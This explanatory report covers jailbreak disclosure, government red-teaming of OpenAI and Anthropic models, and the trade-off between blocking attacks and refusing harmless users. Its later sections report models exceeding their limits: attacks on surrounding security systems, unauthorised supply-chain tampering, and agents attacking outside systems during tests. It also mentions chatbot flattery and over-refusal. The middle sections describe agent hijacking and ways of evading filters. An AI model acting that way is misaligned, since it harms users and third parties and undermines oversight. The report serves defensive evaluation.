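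Transluce decides case by case how to disclose flattery, deception and similar behaviour, and may publish without warning the developer first. Secrecy does little good if there is no quick fix and publication wouldn't help attackers. Publishing can help people choose a safer product or recognise the behaviour in the one they use. A 60-day delay in disclosing a flaw like ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 would have left users unaware of it for weeks while the chatbot encouraged some of them to make dangerous decisions.

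Binding agreements with developers override Transluce's policy. One example is its agreement to work as an embedded assessor at OpenAI. When Transluce publishes a flaw may therefore depend on whether it found the flaw in the public product or while working inside OpenAI.

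## Government testers in Britain and the United States: do reported flaws lead to lasting fixes?

Coordinated disclosure makes models safer only if developers fix the reported flaws and the fixes last. Some of the best evidence on whether this happens comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested successive models from the same companies, so they can see whether earlier fixes worked.

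### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research into more than 30 frontier systems. It compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, or about 40 times as long.

AISI timed how long the expert needed to find an attack that got each model to answer a high share of requests about biological misuse that it had been trained to refuse. The expert beat the earlier model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer. The test recorded whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or a novice could use them.

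The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an improvement "between model generations", which sounds like a general trend. But AISI compared only two systems, did not name their makers, and presented the comparison as an example of progress.

Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose each figure comes from one search, and a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up at any moment. If the two models were equally hard to jailbreak, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one in 43 comparisons. The later model was therefore probably harder to jailbreak, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. If it took only 10 times as long to jailbreak on average, a gap at least this large would still appear 19% of the time.

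How hard a model is to jailbreak can depend almost as much on the type of harm as on the model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Someone who tested only the other harms might have seen no progress. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

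Every system AISI had tested by then was vulnerable to a universal jailbreak. AISI's blog listed no second edition of the report by late October 2026, so there is no later figure measured the same way.

The longer search time doesn't show how much outside testers contributed. According to AISI, safeguards improved after several companies added safety training and real-time monitoring and put more effort into finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. Outside reports help most directly with finding and fixing jailbreaks, and companies might have made the other changes without them. Tracking particular flaws from report to repair is a better way to judge the testers' contribution.

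### Flaws reported to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two institutes in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

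CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. It then found that an attacker could exploit the flaws by also hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A specialist in only ordinary software security or only jailbreaks might have stopped at the first conclusion, but CAISI's team had expertise in both.

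From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, including prototypes. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some describing mistakes in its product setup that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the products, corrected the way it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. AISI then tested again, and the two teams met roughly once a week.

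By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they finished.

Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its jailbreak filters, before and after release. The testers found ways to mislead the filters, disguise harmful requests, and automatically turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic patched some of these flaws individually. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards because a patch would not have stopped related attacks.

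| Tester and target | Flaws reported | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT agent | 2 | Within one business day | Not stated |
| AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards | More than a dozen detailed reports | Product changes, better enforcement, classifier training; time not stated | Repeated rounds |
| Both institutes, Anthropic's filters | Five kinds described, total not stated | Patches and one redesign; time not stated | Later versions of the filters |

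OpenAI had also put its biological safeguards through three other testing campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours. AISI still found problems, but it had advantages that real attackers lack. It could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and switch off some protections, and OpenAI had disabled account bans for it. OpenAI says some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without this help.

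Most of the public evidence about the repairs comes from the companies. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits the institute's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The posts describe successful repairs and do not list reports that a company rejected or flaws it failed to fix.

### Estimating the flaws that everyone missed

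A count of repaired flaws is a poor guide to how many remain. If two groups search separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate the remainder roughly. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose a developer's staff find 40 flaws and outside testers find 30, of which 6 are the same. The outsiders have found 6 of the staff's 40, or 15%. If they found 15% of all the flaws, their 30 must be 15% of the total:

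40 × 30 / 6 = 200

Together, the groups have found 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 different flaws, so an estimated 136 remain unseen. This estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. If chance had produced an overlap of 4 instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 300 flaws instead of 200. An overlap of 9 would have made it 133.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the model has 50 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones. The staff find 30 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and the outsiders find 20 easy and 10 hard. The groups would typically have about 12 easy flaws in common and no hard ones. The formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 flaws, of which 42 are unseen, but the true number unseen is 992. When both groups find the easy flaws, a large overlap makes the model look much safer than it is.

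The opposite error occurs when the groups search different places. Suppose the model has only 120 flaws, and the staff concentrate on the chatbot while the outsiders concentrate on agents. If they have only one flaw in common, the formula gives a total of 1,200. They have found 69 flaws, so 51 remain, but the formula implies that 1,131 remain. With no overlap, the formula would require dividing by zero.

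Flaws that neither group is looking for don't affect the estimate. For example, two teams testing for weapons advice could find all the same jailbreaks and still learn nothing about whether the model flatters users.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts don't contain the numbers needed for this calculation. Anyone attempting it would also have to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. Both groups would have to test the same version, because fixing the staff's findings before the outsiders start removes the overlap. A developer could give two teams identical copies for a month, keep their findings separate, and publish the three totals, which wouldn't reveal how to carry out an attack.

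### Many testers or a few experts

Research on software bounties helps explain why a second group finds flaws that the first one missed. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied public bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that each researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. A new person brings different skills and habits, so a company gains more by attracting many researchers than by relying on a few to keep looking.

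For example, an expert might find five flaws in the first week, two in the second and one in the third, for a total of eight. Three experts with different backgrounds, each working one week, could find up to 15 for the same pay. But if all three found the same five, the company would have done better to keep the first expert for all three weeks.

This argument applies best to flaws that people can find quickly. Universal jailbreaks of strong safeguards often require long, continuous work. If a jailbreak takes one person 50 hours, 50 people who each try for an hour may find nothing. A large total of jailbreaks may also be mostly variations on a few, as in Gray Swan's Arena contest.

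A developer can let a small government team read its monitors' reasoning, but giving hundreds of bounty hunters the same access would make leaks much more likely. Anthropic therefore uses both specialist teams and public bounties. It says the bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can uncover complex flaws that take deep technical knowledge to find. It doesn't publish how many serious flaws come from each source, so outsiders can't tell which gives better value.

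Maillart and colleagues also found that new bounty programmes drew researchers away from older ones, because new ones still have easy bugs to find. AI developers release models so often that each launch may draw testers away from older models in the same way.

### New jailbreaks after each repair

Critics of this testing can point out that a patch may stop one jailbreak but not the next, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives them some support. Before releasing the model in July 2026, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of one A100, a powerful AI chip, running for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years.

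OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on a set of hacking tasks. The model completed 10% of the tasks with its safeguards running, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private testing organisations also attacked the model over more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch.

AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked throughout long tasks. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. These times aren't directly comparable with the seven hours in the Trends Report, because AISI was testing for a different harm and had extensive inside information. But AISI's repeated success shows that a fall from 10% to zero on one jailbreak is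 poor evidence that the next one will fail.

Old jailbreaks can also start working again on a new model. To guard against this, OpenAI retests each new model against the jailbreaks from earlier rounds, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On OpenAI's collection of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't include any requests that separate filters would have caught.

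This is good evidence that OpenAI's models can keep and extend their resistance to attacks like those in the collection, but weaker evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet. Attackers' tools are also improving. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. With better tools, an expert might need less time to break a model even if its safeguards had not weakened.

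A fix can be useful even if it doesn't last. AISI argues that a given level of AI ability becomes cheaper to build over time, so people will eventually be able to get it from models without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this. For example, if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a six-month delay gives companies time to use the model to fix their own software.

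Patching a model delays attackers less if an equally capable model has weak safeguards, because they can use that one instead. Two of the four models that FAR.AI tested in July had weak safeguards, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Bringing the least protected models up to that standard might delay attackers more than another patch to the best protected one.

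Retesting also depends on the developer's permission. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. This followed the July incident in which AI agents attacked outside systems during AISI's tests. AISI can still examine models after release, but people are then already using a model with any flaw it finds.

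### The cost to harmless users

Stopping more jailbreaks may also mean refusing more harmless requests, as with Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes biology figures on both sides of this trade-off for three models.

| Score on biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the most dangerous requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
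| Safe answers to requests with both good and bad uses | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Safety improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but needless refusals doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. Astra still did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, which suggests that training can make a model both safer and more useful over time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra was both safer and more useful than Sol across a wider set of requests, though the biology scores don't fit that claim.

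The scores cover only the model's own refusals, not blocks by separate filters. OpenAI says the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges that this can cause problems for harmless users. When a filter blocks a prompt, users can retry it on a weaker model. For Astra, OpenAI warned that extra checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It didn't estimate how often, so outsiders can't weigh the interruptions against the attacks prevented.

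### Other safety work

Time spent on jailbreaks may also take people away from dangers that don't involve an attacker. Astra improved in one respect but may have got worse in another. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This result and OpenAI's can both be right because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have concluded that such behaviour had become less common.

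AISI's result doesn't show that work on jailbreaks led OpenAI to neglect the problem. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen protections against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. Some of the work serves both purposes, since a monitor that stops an agent from attacking an outside system can help whether the attack was the user's idea or the model's. To find out whether jailbreak testing displaces other work, outsiders would need to know how developers divide staff and computing power between the two. OpenAI has published the computing time it spent searching for GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, but no comparable total for its other safety research.
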